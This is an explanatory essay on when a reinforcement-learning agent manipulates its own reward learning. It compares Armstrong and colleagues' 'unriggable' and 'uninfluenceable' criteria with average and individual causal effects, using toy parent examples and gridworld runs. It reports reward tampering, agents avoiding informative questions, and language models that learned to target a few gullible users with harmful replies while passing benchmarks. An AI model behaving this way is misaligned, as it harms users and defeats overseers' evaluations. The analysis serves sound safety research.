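# Individual and Average Causal Effects as Tests of Whether an Agent Manipulates Its Reward

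## Agents that can affect their own reward, and two ways to measure the effect

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a software agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. The reward function is the rule that converts events into these numbers, and writing a good one is hard. Designers usually begin with a simple proxy for what they want, watch the agent find an unintended shortcut to a high score, and then add the requirements they had forgotten. Many researchers therefore have the system learn its reward function from people, for instance from their choices, ratings or answers to questions.

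An agent can do little to influence which reward function it learns if the learning ends before it begins to act. If it learns while acting, its actions help determine what evidence it receives, and so which reward function it ends up with. Some reward functions are easier to score well on than others, so an agent that maximises whichever one it finally learns gains by learning an easy one. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, observed that human feedback then becomes a target of optimisation. They mention an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password. Because it earns reward when the user enters the password correctly, it has an incentive to tell the user the password.

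*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of the same problem. An agent on a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function rewards it for rocks, which the agent can correct by visiting the user. Two other tiles hold the reward function's settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and the agent can flip each setting between −1 and +1 by stepping on its tile. A standard agent, which maximises the reward it will observe, sets both to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. The optimisation has worked as intended, because more reward is available under the altered reward function.

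Whether an agent manipulates its reward is thus at least partly a causal question about how much its choices affect what it learns to value. Statisticians measure such effects in two ways. An individual causal effect is the difference that a choice makes in a single case, and an average causal effect is the mean of those differences over many cases. One test for manipulation requires that the agent's choices have no effect on the learned reward on average, while a stricter test requires that they have no effect in any case. An agent can pass the first test and fail the second, as a very small example shows.

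### The child and the two parents

In each of a fixed number of rounds, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation from its surroundings. The record of these actions and observations is a history. A policy is a rule for what the agent does after each possible history. A reward function gives a score to each complete history. A reward-learning process assigns a probability to each reward function, given the history. This definition of learning is very broad, and as Armstrong notes in *Learning and manipulating learning*, an introduction to the paper for a wider audience, it even covers an AI system that writes down its own reward function and then follows it.

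A possible world is one full setting of the background facts that the agent does not control. Armstrong and colleagues work with environments, which may include chance events. To compare two policies in the same world, the world must also fix the outcome of every chance event, so that a policy and a world together determine the whole history. The prior is the probability the agent assigns to each possible world before it acts.

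In another example, a child cannot decide whether to become a banker or a doctor and will ask one parent. Armstrong and colleagues assume that either parent would give a definite answer and that the first answer settles the question. There are two reward functions, Banker and Doctor. Banker is easier to satisfy because it yields 10 points whatever the child does, while Doctor yields 1. The child's only decision is which parent to ask. Each parent would give one of two answers, so there are four possible worlds, labelled below with the mother's answer first.

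| World | Learned if the child asks the mother | Learned if the child asks the father | Individual effect of asking the mother rather than the father | Prior 1: parents agree | Prior 2: all worlds equally likely | Prior 3: mother "banker", father "doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB | Banker | Banker | none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| BD | Banker | Doctor | Banker instead of Doctor (+9 points) | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
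| DB | Doctor | Banker | Doctor instead of Banker (−9 points) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| DD | Doctor | Doctor | none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The child's prior determines how much weight each individual effect in the fourth column gets in the average, but it doesn't change the effects themselves.

Under the first prior the parents always agree, so asking either one only reveals an answer that is already settled. The two worlds in which the choice of parent matters have probability zero, so there is no individual effect in any world with positive probability. The child learns Banker with probability 1/2 whichever parent is asked, so there is no distributional effect, meaning that the choice of parent doesn't change the probabilities of the outcomes. The average effect is also zero.

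The second prior gives each world probability 1/4. The mother says "banker" in BB and BD, and the father says it in BB and DB, so each says it with probability 1/2 and there is again no distributional effect. The average effect in points is 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 9 + 1/4 × (−9) + 1/4 × 0 = 0. Yet in BD and DB, which together have probability 1/2, the choice of parent decides the child's career, although the child does not know which parent would say "banker".

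Under the third prior, the child is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Only one world is possible, and the individual effect, the average effect and the child's gain are all 9 points. The distribution puts all its probability on Banker if the child asks the mother and on Doctor if the child asks the father, so the two distributions differ as much as possible. A child who wants a high score asks the mother, and in effect chooses a career by deciding whom to ask.

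Armstrong and colleagues call the learning process uninfluenceable under the first prior, which roughly means that the agent is learning a fact that its actions cannot change. The process is influenceable under the second prior, but it is still unriggable because the expected reward function does not depend on the policy, whatever the history so far. Under the third prior, it is riggable. Everitt and colleagues, however, use "uninfluenceable" for any process whose expected output is the same regardless of the agent's actions, which is the condition that Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable.

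### Three conditions, from strict to lenient

The table has the form statisticians call potential outcomes. Holland (1986) described this scheme in *Statistics and Causal Inference* and credited it mainly to Donald Rubin. Each unit u, such as a patient or a plot of land, has two potential responses, Y_t(u) if it receives the treatment and Y_c(u) if it receives the control. The causal effect on that unit is Y_t(u) − Y_c(u), and the average causal effect is the mean of this difference over all units. In the parent example, the unit is a possible world, the treatment is a policy, and the response is the learned reward function.

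Holland stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. "The effect of asking the mother" has no meaning until we name the alternative. Some work on influence therefore compares everything with a single baseline. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which deals with AI systems that shift what their users want, compares how a person's preferences develop under a given policy with how they would have developed under a baseline policy, which in some settings is one of minimal intervention. The conditions below need no baseline if we require them to hold for every pair of policies available to the agent.

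Write R_π(u) for the reward function that the agent learns in world u when it follows policy π. Where the learning process leaves some probability on each of several reward functions, R_π(u) stands for their weighted mixture, because an agent that maximises expected reward acts exactly as if that mixture were its reward function. For two policies π and π′ the conditions are:

1. Equal in every world: R_π(u) = R_π′(u) for every world u to which the prior gives a probability above zero.
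2. Equal in distribution: P(R_π = r) = P(R_π′ = r) for every reward function r.
3. Equal in expectation: E[R_π] = E[R_π′], where E[R_π] is the sum of P(u) × R_π(u) over all worlds.

Averaging reward functions means averaging their scores. The mixture of half Banker and half Doctor gives each history half of its Banker score plus half of its Doctor score, which is 5.5 points here.

The first condition implies the second. If the two policies lead to the same reward function in every relevant world, then the same worlds produce r under π and π′, so their total probability is the same. The second implies the third because an expectation depends only on the possible values and their probabilities. In their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Miguel Hernán and James Robins call the claim that a treatment has no effect on anyone the "sharp causal null hypothesis". They note that this hypothesis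 implies there is no average effect, but the converse does not hold.

Neither implication holds in reverse. The prior with four equally likely worlds satisfies the second condition but violates the first. Separating the second from the third requires another option, such as asking nobody, because when the outcome can only be Banker or Doctor, the probability of Banker determines both the distribution and the mean. In a version of the example that Armstrong and colleagues simulated, an agent that asks neither parent has an equal mixture of the two reward functions in every world. A child who asks the mother ends up with pure Banker half the time and pure Doctor the other half. The expected reward function is the same in both cases, but the distributions have no outcome in common. *Learning and manipulating learning* makes the same point with a coin that has landed out of sight. By choosing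 whether to look, an AI system can change the variance of its reward function but not its expectation.

### What an experiment can show

The second and third conditions differ from the first in the kind of evidence that bears on them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers: association (what goes together with what), intervention (what will happen if one acts in a certain way), and counterfactuals (what would have happened if one had acted otherwise).

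Suppose an experimenter recruits many families, tosses a coin for each to decide which parent the child asks, and records the answers. The next table gives the expected results for families in which the parents always agree, families in which their answers are unrelated (as under the second prior), and families in which they always disagree, with BD and DB equally common.

| Parents' answers | "Banker" among children who ask the mother | "Banker" among children who ask the father | Families in which the choice of parent matters | If the mother said "banker", chance that the father would have said it too |
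|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 1/2 | 1/2 | none | 1 |
| Unrelated | 1/2 | 1/2 | half | 1/2 |
| Always disagree | 1/2 | 1/2 | all | 0 |

The second and third columns contain interventional quantities, which the experimenter measures by setting the policy and counting the results. They are the same in all three rows, so the experimenter cannot tell the rows apart, however many families take part. The last two columns are counterfactual, since they compare what happened in a family with what would have happened in the same family under the other policy. These differ as widely as possible between rows. If the shares in the second and third columns were unequal, that would prove the choice matters in some families, but because they are equal, it could matter in none of them or in every one.

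*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the general reason, which is that nobody can rerun a trial to see how the people who received a drug would have fared without it. Holland called this inability to observe both responses on the same unit the fundamental problem of causal inference. A child could ask the father after asking the mother, but his answer shows what he would have said if asked first only if we assume that the first conversation did not affect him.

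In terms of potential outcomes, the interventional columns depend on the separate distributions of R_π and R_π′, while the counterfactual columns depend on their joint distribution. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) reorganises Pearl's layers along these lines, from single potential outcomes to joint and individual ones. Finding the joint distribution requires a model of the mechanism as well as data. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes the task as modelling the observed and hypothetical courses of events together and reconciling them, which in Pearl's framework requires a fully specified causal model. The first table amounts to such a model because it lists both answers for every family, which no record of actual conversations would do.

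### Averages over one agent's uncertainty and averages over people

So far, "average" has meant two different things. In the parent example, there is one child and one pair of parents, and the average is over worlds that the child cannot tell apart, only one of which is real. When the effects in BD and DB cancel, they do so only in the child's expectations. If the real world is BD, the choice of parent still has its full effect. In Holland's paper, by contrast, a probability is just a proportion of units in a population, where all the units exist and each has its own effect.

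Hernán and Robins illustrate the population sense with twenty members of the family of Zeus, all candidates for a heart transplant. Ten would die with the transplant and ten would die without it, so the average effect on mortality is zero and the distribution of outcomes is the same either way. But the transplant would kill six of them, including Zeus, save another six, and make no difference to the remaining eight. A hospital administrator may find the average informative, but Zeus would want to know how the transplant would affect him.

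When an AI system has many users, an average can hide its effects even if none cancel out, because the system may affect only a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to obtain approval from simulated users. In one setting, which resembled therapy, only 2% of the users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to recognise these users from cues about their character. It encouraged their destructive wishes and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Even if every gameable user received a harmful reply and no other user did, the rate of harmful replies across the population would rise by only two percentage points. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the model before training. The experiment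 does not test either criterion directly, because the users were simulated and the reward was approval itself, with no separate reward function for the model to learn. But it does show that a model can learn to concentrate its influence on a small group.

Unriggability requires the agent's average effect to be zero after every history, including histories in which the agent has picked up a cue about the user. An agent that can tell gullible users from sceptical ones, and can push the gullible users' answers in a direction it prefers, therefore violates the condition even if its effects cancel out in the average over all users.

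### Carey's guess

The link between these statistical notions and the terms of Armstrong and colleagues goes back to a brief online exchange. In *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Armstrong (2020) translated the framework of the parent example into that of Everitt and colleagues. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Carey asked for a fuller account of the distinction. Carey guessed that uninfluenceability seems similar to requiring a zero individual treatment effect of D on R, and that "riggability" would then correspond to a zero average treatment effect.

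Carey must have meant unriggability in this comment, since a process is riggable when the average effect differs from zero. Carey also left D undefined. In Armstrong's post, D stands for data, the part of the agent's observations that carries information about the reward function. With this meaning, the second half of the guess fails in the parent example. If the answer is fixed at "banker", the child learns Banker, and if it is fixed at "doctor", the child learns Doctor, so the data have a large average effect under every prior. The guess fits the example if the treatment is instead the agent's policy, which here is the choice of which parent to ask.

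R also needs a careful definition, because it could mean either the correct reward function or the agent's current belief about it. Suppose the parents always agree. A child who asks a parent ends up with Banker or Doctor, and a child who asks nobody ends up with an even mixture of the two, so asking changes the outcome in every possible world. Armstrong and colleagues still class this process as uninfluenceable, and rightly so, because asking changes only the child's belief about which career is correct. Carey's first equation, which bans individual effects, is plausible if R is the correct reward function, but if R is the agent's belief, it would rule out learning anything.

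## The case for requiring no average effect

A ban on average effects can cover the agent's beliefs and still let it learn, whereas a ban on individual effects cannot. For example, a child who asks a parent is allowed to change their mind in every possible world, as long as the changes cancel in expectation. So nobody has to decide beforehand which reward function is correct.

### The definition

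Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process ρ unriggable for a prior ξ if, after every history h_m, the sum

Σ P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) × e_ρ(h_n)

is the same for every policy π. The interaction lasts n rounds, h_m is the history after m of them, and h_n is a complete history. The sum runs over all complete histories. P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) is the probability of h_n for an agent that started with the prior ξ, has seen h_m and follows π from then on. The last term, e_ρ(h_n), is the mixture of reward functions that the process yields at the end of h_n, with each reward function R weighted by its probability P(R | h_n, ρ). The whole sum is thus the reward function that the agent can expect to end up with. Two policies must agree on the score this function gives to every complete history, which is more than agreeing on how many points the agent expects to earn.

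The words "after every history" matter when the child can learn something before asking. Suppose all four combinations of parental answers are equally likely, and the child overhears the mother on the telephone and learns what she would say. Overhearing does not count as asking, so the career is still open. If the mother favours banking, asking her now leads to Banker for certain, while asking the father leads to Banker or Doctor with equal probability. The child therefore expects 10 points from asking the mother and 5.5 from asking the father. The process is riggable, even though the plans "ask the mother" and "ask the father" have the same average result before the child overhears anything. A child who asks the mother when she favours banking and the father otherwise ends up with Banker with probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

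The definition takes account only of what the agent has already seen. An earlier proposal, in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), went further. The paper describes an agent that considers two values, baking cakes and causing deaths, and gives each a probability of 1/2 of being right. The agent can produce three units of the easy one or one unit of the hard one, and it will learn which is easy before it has to act. If it asks about its values, a reliable source will tell it that the hard one is right. An agent that asks will therefore produce one unit of the right thing, worth 1. An agent that doesn't ask will produce three units of something that has an even chance of being right, for an expected value of 1.5, so it avoids asking. Yet the probability that baking cakes is right averages 1/2 whether or not the agent asks.

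Armstrong's remedy was to require a zero average effect given any fact, including facts the agent has not discovered. If cake is the easy option, asking lowers the probability of cake from 1/2 to 0, so the process fails this requirement. Under the later definition, the process is riggable if the agent finds out which option is easy before it decides whether to ask, but not if it finds out afterwards, although the agent avoids the question in both cases. Armstrong doubted whether the stricter condition was usable, and suggested that the facts it covers might need to be restricted.

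### No expected drift

If the sum does not depend on the policy, we can leave the policy out and write e_ρ(h_m) for the agent's estimate after history h_m. Suppose the agent now takes an action a and receives an observation o. Grouping the complete histories by this next observation splits the sum into one part for each o:

e_ρ(h_m) = Σ P(o | h_m a, ξ) × e_ρ(h_m a o)

The right-hand side is the average of the estimates the agent might hold after the next round, and it equals the present estimate whatever action the agent takes. A sequence with this property is a martingale. The child with four equally likely worlds is an example, since the even mixture it starts with is also the average of what it may learn from either parent. If the child is instead certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", no such starting estimate exists, because the expected result depends on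 which parent the child plans to ask.

Honest learning about facts has the same property, as Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* shows. For a hypothesis H and a possible piece of evidence E, P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E), so the average of the possible later beliefs is the present belief. Nobody can plan an inquiry that will, on average, raise their confidence in a fixed proposition, but they can plan one that is likely to raise it. For example, someone who is 80% confident may have a 90% chance of moving up to 85%, but must then have a 10% chance of falling to 35%.

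A Bayesian, who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, keeps this balance automatically as long as the proposition is fixed. "I will end up as a banker" is not a fixed proposition for a child who can choose its adviser, so a designer who wants the balance has to build it into the learning process. Armstrong called this requirement "conservation of expected ethics" and compared it with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that, roughly, people who know what their future probabilities will be must adopt them now. Armstrong wrote in *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough* (2016) that an agent that conserves expected ethics can try to get more information but cannot bias the direction of the update.

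### Losing reward for certain

The best argument for unriggability concerns behaviour that is worse according to every reward function the agent might learn. It therefore doesn't depend on a view about what the agent should have learned, as criticisms of manipulation usually do.

In a version of the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother subtracts 1 point under both reward functions.

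| Choice | Score under Banker | Score under Doctor | Reward function learned | Score the child receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is one point better under both Banker and Doctor. The child asks the mother anyway, because it compares 9 points as a banker with 1 point as a doctor. If the four worlds were equally likely, the process would be unriggable. The child would then expect 4.5 points from asking the mother and 5.5 from asking the father, so it would ask the father.

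Armstrong and colleagues call the first child's behaviour sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy π′ does this relative to another policy π, after a given history, if every outcome possible under π scores higher than every outcome possible under π′, according to every reward function that the process could produce. The child can also foresee its regret, because it knows that once it is a banker, it will judge that asking the father would have scored 10. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. Ryan Carey noted in a comment on Armstrong's 2016 post that Arntzenius's principle of Weak Desire Reflection is roughly the same as conservation of expected ethics.

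Armstrong and colleagues prove (Proposition 6) that an agent which maximises its expected score under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. If it did, there would be a better policy π, and for each candidate reward function we could pick a threshold above every score the agent's policy could get and below every score π could get. A mixture of reward functions gets the corresponding mixture of thresholds. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same expected reward function and hence to the same expected threshold. The expected score of π is above this threshold and the agent's is below it, so the agent would not be maximising its expected score.

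This proof needs a condition that Armstrong and colleagues leave out. The thresholds are consistent only if no mixture of some candidate reward functions equals a mixture of others. Any two different reward functions meet this condition, so Banker and Doctor do. The next table describes a case with four reward functions that do not. The agent chooses a or b, a fair coin is tossed, and the result determines which row the agent learns.

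| Learned after | Score of a, heads | Score of a, tails | Score of b, heads | Score of b, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, heads | 9 | −11 | 10 | 10 |
| a, tails | −11 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| b, heads | −1 | −1 | 0 | 20 |
| b, tails | −1 | −1 | 20 | 0 |

The first two rows average to (−1, −1, 10, 10), and so do the last two, which makes the process unriggable. An agent that chooses a always receives 9, and one that chooses b always receives 0, so the agent chooses a. But in every row, both scores for b are higher than both scores for a, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty even though the process is unriggable. The example is contrived, since each reward function depends on how the coin landed, but it shows that unriggability alone does not guarantee the proposition's conclusion.

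According to Theorem 7, a learning process is riggable exactly when some relabelling makes the optimal agent sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling keeps the learning process but replaces the reward functions, so that mixtures of the old functions become the same mixtures of the new ones. The child with the predictable parents illustrates why a riggable process always has a relabelling that forces this sacrifice. We can replace Banker with a function that gives 1 point for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and Doctor with one that gives −1 and 0. The child then gets 1 point if it asks the mother and 0 if it asks the father, so it asks the mother, although asking the father is one point better under both functions. The paper's proof uses the same construction for any riggable process. The other direction of the theorem relies on Proposition 6 and needs the same extra condition.

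The theorem shows that the fault is in the learning process. A riggable process may produce sensible behaviour with the rewards its designers had in mind and senseless behaviour with other rewards of the same structure. The theorem does not show how often realistic rewards would lead to senseless behaviour.

### Two runs in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the parent example on a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, in the second column from the left. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money is one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south. Banker gives 10 points for reaching the money, Doctor gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both deduct 0.1 per turn. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function, and until then the agent has an even mixture of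 the two. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, or walks into a wall.

The agents used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. There were 36 situations, one for each combination of twelve squares and three states of belief. For comparison, a second agent's reward function was whatever the mother would say if asked, whether or not the agent asked her. Each setup ran 1,000 times.

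In one run, the agent knew from the start that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The comparison agent went straight north and scored 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The ordinary agent walked to the mother, heard her answer, walked back and then collected the money, which took five turns and scored 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The trip gave it no information, but without the trip its reward function would have stayed an even mixture and the money would have been worth only half as much. Compared with going straight north, the detour loses 0.4 points under both Banker and Doctor, so the loss is certain.

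In another run, both parents would say "doctor" and the agent knew it. The comparison agent fetched the stethoscope for 0.9 points. The ordinary agent asked nobody and took the money. This was worth 1/2 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points under its even mixture, whereas asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope would have earned 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The agent scored −0.1 under Doctor, which both parents would have endorsed. The process is still riggable even though the parents agree, because the agent can choose between learning Doctor and staying undecided. The agent's behaviour isn't a certain sacrifice, since taking the money is best under Banker. Riggable processes can therefore produce faults other than sacrificing reward with certainty.

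Armstrong described this refusal to ask in 2015. His agent is unsure whether to value cake or death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it knows that it would hear "cake" if it asked. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leads to three deaths, each valued at one half, for a total of 1.5. The gridworld scores also follow from arithmetic, but the simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm finds these policies without being designed to manipulate.

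### What the criterion offers in practice

An unriggable process is also easier to train on. *Reward function learning* (2018), an earlier presentation of these ideas, describes a robot that can cook or wash and can set its own reward by pushing a lever. Its best plan is to cook two pizzas and then push the lever to "cooking", which earns nothing itself but makes the pizzas count in full. Q-learning fails here because it credits the pizzas when they are cooked, while the reward function is still undecided. The gridworld avoids this by ending each episode as soon as the agent collects something. An unriggable process does not have the problem, because maximising the learned reward is equivalent to maximising one ordinary reward function that credits each step according to the agent's estimate at the time.

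Another advantage of averages is that an experimenter can measure them. If the coin-toss experiment assigned 1,000 families to each parent, and about half the answers were "banker", the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. Even a result that differs from zero is useful, because it shows how large the problem is. *Reward function learning* concedes that learning from human feedback is generally riggable, since the agent's actions affect the feedback, and suggests that designers might accept a little rigging in exchange for other benefits.

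Testing the full definition is much harder than comparing two means. With two actions and two possible observations per round, there are 262,144 histories before the tenth round, and the average effect must be zero after each of them. An experimenter can check only broad groups of histories, and opposite effects within a group may cancel. A good average result can also lead people to assume that there is no individual effect. In a comment under *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez SUTVA is mostly not necessary* (2026), a blog post about a standard assumption in causal inference, Andrew Gelman complains that statisticians first insist that they can estimate only the average effect and then "carry it around as if it implied an individual effect", a mistake he admits to making in textbooks.

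Designers can also make a learning process unriggable by correcting its results. Armstrong and colleagues give a procedure that adds a correction to the learned reward function after each action, so that the average is the same whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent always learns R after one action, but learns either R or R′ after another, depending on a coin flip. The procedure leaves the result of the first action unchanged. For the second, it replaces R with 3/2 R − 1/2 R′ and R′ with an even mixture of the two, so that the average is again R. The process is now unriggable, but half the time the second action leaves the agent with a reward function that nobody proposed as a goal and that penalises success by the standard of R′.

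### Dependence on the prior

The definition uses the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. A child who considers all four combinations of answers equally likely has an unriggable process, even if the mother would actually say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the choice of parent therefore makes a difference of 9 points. If every family were like this one, the average effect across families would also be 9 points, and a randomised experiment would detect it. Conversely, a child who wrongly believes that the parents disagree has a riggable process, and may give up a point to ask the mother when the father would have given the same answer.

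One defence of the criterion is that an agent acts on its own beliefs. A child who sees no difference between the parents has no reason to prefer one of them for the sake of an easier career, so any influence it has is accidental. This is a good reply to the worry that the agent will steer its learning on purpose. But it doesn't help people whose answers the agent changes by accident, and it holds only as long as the agent's false belief does. *Reward function learning* notes that the same learning process can become riggable just because the agent knows more. In its example, a robot adopts the wishes of whichever person it asks first, either an adult or an infant, and the infant answers at random. The process is unriggable while the robot can predict neither answer, but becomes riggable once the robot knows what the adult will say.

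An agent that learns from experience will pick up such knowledge. Suppose it deals with many families in turn and starts by treating every frequency of "banker" answers as equally likely, for both mothers and fathers. After fifty mothers have said "banker" and fifty fathers "doctor", it gives the next mother a 51/52 chance of saying "banker" and the next father a 1/52 chance. Because the definition covers every history, including this one, the process was riggable from the beginning, even though the first choice of parent had no average effect. An agent that always assigned a probability of one half for each new family, whatever the earlier ones had said, would pass, even though it could keep turning children into bankers without expecting to.

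## The case for requiring no individual effect

The stricter test requires a rule that fixes the correct reward function for each possible world before the agent acts. The agent's actions can then help it learn which reward function is correct, but cannot change which one is. An agent that only expects its effects to cancel out does not pass.

### Learning as finding out a fact

Armstrong and colleagues start from a rule η that states, for each possible world u, how probable it is that each reward function R is the correct one. Usually the rule just names one reward function per world. The agent does not know which world it is in, so after a complete history h_n it averages over the worlds that are still possible:

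P(R | h_n, η, ξ) = Σ P(R | η, u) × P(u | h_n, ξ)

The sum runs over all worlds u, and P(u | h_n, ξ) is the posterior probability of u for an agent with prior ξ that has seen h_n. A learning process ρ is uninfluenceable for ξ if some rule η makes this sum equal P(R | h_n, ρ) for every reward function R and every complete history h_n.

If the child's parents always agree, the rule is Banker in BB and Doctor in DD. If the mother says "banker", only BB is possible, so the sum and the child's learning process both give Banker a probability of 1. If all four worlds are equally likely, no rule works. When the mother says "banker", the child is certain of Banker while BB and BD are equally likely, so the rule must assign Banker to both. But when the father says "doctor", the child is certain of Doctor while BD and DD are equally likely, so the rule must assign Doctor to both. These requirements contradict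 each other in BD, where the choice of parent makes a difference.

The child can avoid it by deciding beforehand what a disagreement would mean. One possible rule is to weight both parents equally, so that an even mixture of Banker and Doctor is correct whenever the parents disagree. The next table lists the probability of Banker under this rule for a child who thinks the four worlds are equally likely and can ask only one question.

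| World | Correct probability of Banker | Child's estimate after asking the mother | After asking the father | After asking nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| BD | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| DB | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| DD | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A single answer no longer settles the question, because the other parent might disagree.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because a Bayesian's probability for each world stays the same on average and the estimate is a weighted sum of these probabilities. In the table, each of the last three columns averages 1/2.

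This balance holds for the probability of each reward function separately, which repairs the proof that an agent never sacrifices reward with certainty. In the counterexample with four reward functions, choosing a leads to one of two functions, and choosing b leads to one of the other two. Only the mixtures are equal. Under an uninfluenceable process, each function must have the same probability after a as after b. The expected threshold in the proof is therefore the same for both policies, and the extra condition on mixtures is unnecessary.

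An uninfluenceable process also gives the agent no reason to avoid a question that carries no penalty and has no side effects. In Armstrong's example of cake and death, the agent knows that a reliable source would name whichever option is harder, yet it considers both equally likely to be correct until it asks. This is inconsistent with Bayesian updating on a fixed rule. If the source's answer defines what is correct, an agent that learns cake is easy can infer the answer. It then expects to produce one unit of the right thing whether it asks or not, so it no longer gains by staying ignorant.

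However, the definition depends on the prior. If a child wrongly believes that the parents always agree, its process counts as uninfluenceable even if it follows whichever parent it asks first, because the child assigns probability zero to the worlds in which they disagree. It is safer to write a rule that also covers those worlds and derive the estimates from it. A false prior can then still mislead the agent about which reward function is correct, but it can't make the correct one depend on what the agent does.

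### Target and estimate

Armstrong and colleagues draw both kinds of process as causal graphs, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the graph of a general learning process, the policy affects the actions and the environment affects the observations. The actions and observations form the history, and an arrow runs from the complete history to the reward function, so there is a path from the policy to the reward function. In the graph of an uninfluenceable process, the arrow into the reward function comes from the environment instead. The policy still affects the final score, since the agent can do well or badly, but it doesn't affect how the score is calculated.

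In the graph of a general process, "reward function" means what the agent has come to believe about the correct reward function, while in the graph of an uninfluenceable process it means the correct reward function itself.

Carey's guess that uninfluenceability resembles a zero individual effect therefore holds for effects on the target but not for effects on the estimate. In BB, asking the mother instead of nobody raises the child's estimate from 1/2 to 3/4 and leaves the target at 1. Banning individual effects on the estimate would guarantee an uninfluenceable process, because the estimate reached in each world could serve as the rule. But the ban would also make every question useless.

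If R is the target, Carey's equation works even when D stands for data, as it does in Armstrong's post. In the design the post discusses, an arrow runs from the user's true reward function to the data, and none runs back. So a forged answer would change what the agent believes about the user's reward function but not the function itself.

Besides a zero effect on the target, the definition requires the estimates to follow from the target through Bayesian updating. Without this second requirement, a designer could declare that the mother's opinion is the target and then build a child that obeys whichever parent it asks first. The child could not affect the target, but it could still choose which parent's opinion to act on.

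Even an agent that meets both requirements can affect what happens in a particular world. Suppose that banking and medicine are equally easy and the child must choose a career after asking one question. It has no motive to prefer either parent, because it cannot expect either question to make the target easier. But in BD, it becomes a banker if it asks the mother and a doctor if it asks the father. A ban on individual effects on the target therefore does not rule out individual effects on people.

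### Fixing the chance events

An environment, as Armstrong and colleagues define it, gives only the probability of each next observation, given the history and the action. Unlike a possible world, it need not settle every chance event. Suppose each parent will toss a coin when asked. A single environment describes this, so a child who knows about the coins already knows which environment it is in. But the same environment also describes parents who tossed one coin together yesterday and will both report the result, because in both cases either parent says "banker" with probability 1/2. With the shared coin, asking reveals a settled fact, while with separate coins, the choice of parent can change the answer.

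Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, works out this difference. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings.) Armstrong imagines several agents that share an "environment policy", which fixes the starting state and, for every state on every turn, the result of each action and what an agent would observe. Agents in the same state who take the same action on the same turn therefore get the same result. An environment policy is a possible world in the sense needed here.

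In Armstrong's example, an agent chooses between two actions, each of which leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. If separate chance events decide the outcomes, there are four possible environment policies, each with probability 1/4. If a hidden starting state decides both, there are two, each with probability 1/2. The first case matches the prior under which the parents' answers are unrelated, and the second matches the prior under which the parents always agree. A single agent cannot tell the two environments apart, but two agents sharing an environment might be able to, because one could hear "banker" from the mother while the other heard "doctor" from the father. This happens with probability 1/4 if the answers are unrelated and never if the parents always agree.

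Armstrong proves that, for any fixed number of turns, every environment has a deterministic counterpart in which all the uncertainty is about the starting state. Agents that share the counterpart see the same combinations of histories, with the same probabilities, as agents that share the original. Armstrong builds the counterpart by attaching a complete environment policy to the starting state, after which events unfold deterministically. The general method turns the five-state example into an environment with 488,281,250 states, although Armstrong also gives an equivalent one with only eight. A designer can use any equivalent version, because they all allow the same set of processes that learn only about the starting state.

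Armstrong's construction treats the outcomes of different actions as independent unless the original model connects them through a shared state. If a designer specifies only that each parent says "banker" half the time, the construction therefore produces four equally likely worlds, even if the parents actually tossed one coin together.

*Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an earlier forum post by Armstrong, uses the starting state directly in its definitions. A learning process is "initial-state determined" if all uncertainty about the correct reward function comes from uncertainty about the starting state. It is uninfluenceable if it has this property in some counterfactually equivalent environment. Two environments are counterfactually equivalent if agents sharing one of them could not tell which one they were in, even by comparing their histories. Using an equivalent environment allows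 the definition to cover processes with later chance events.

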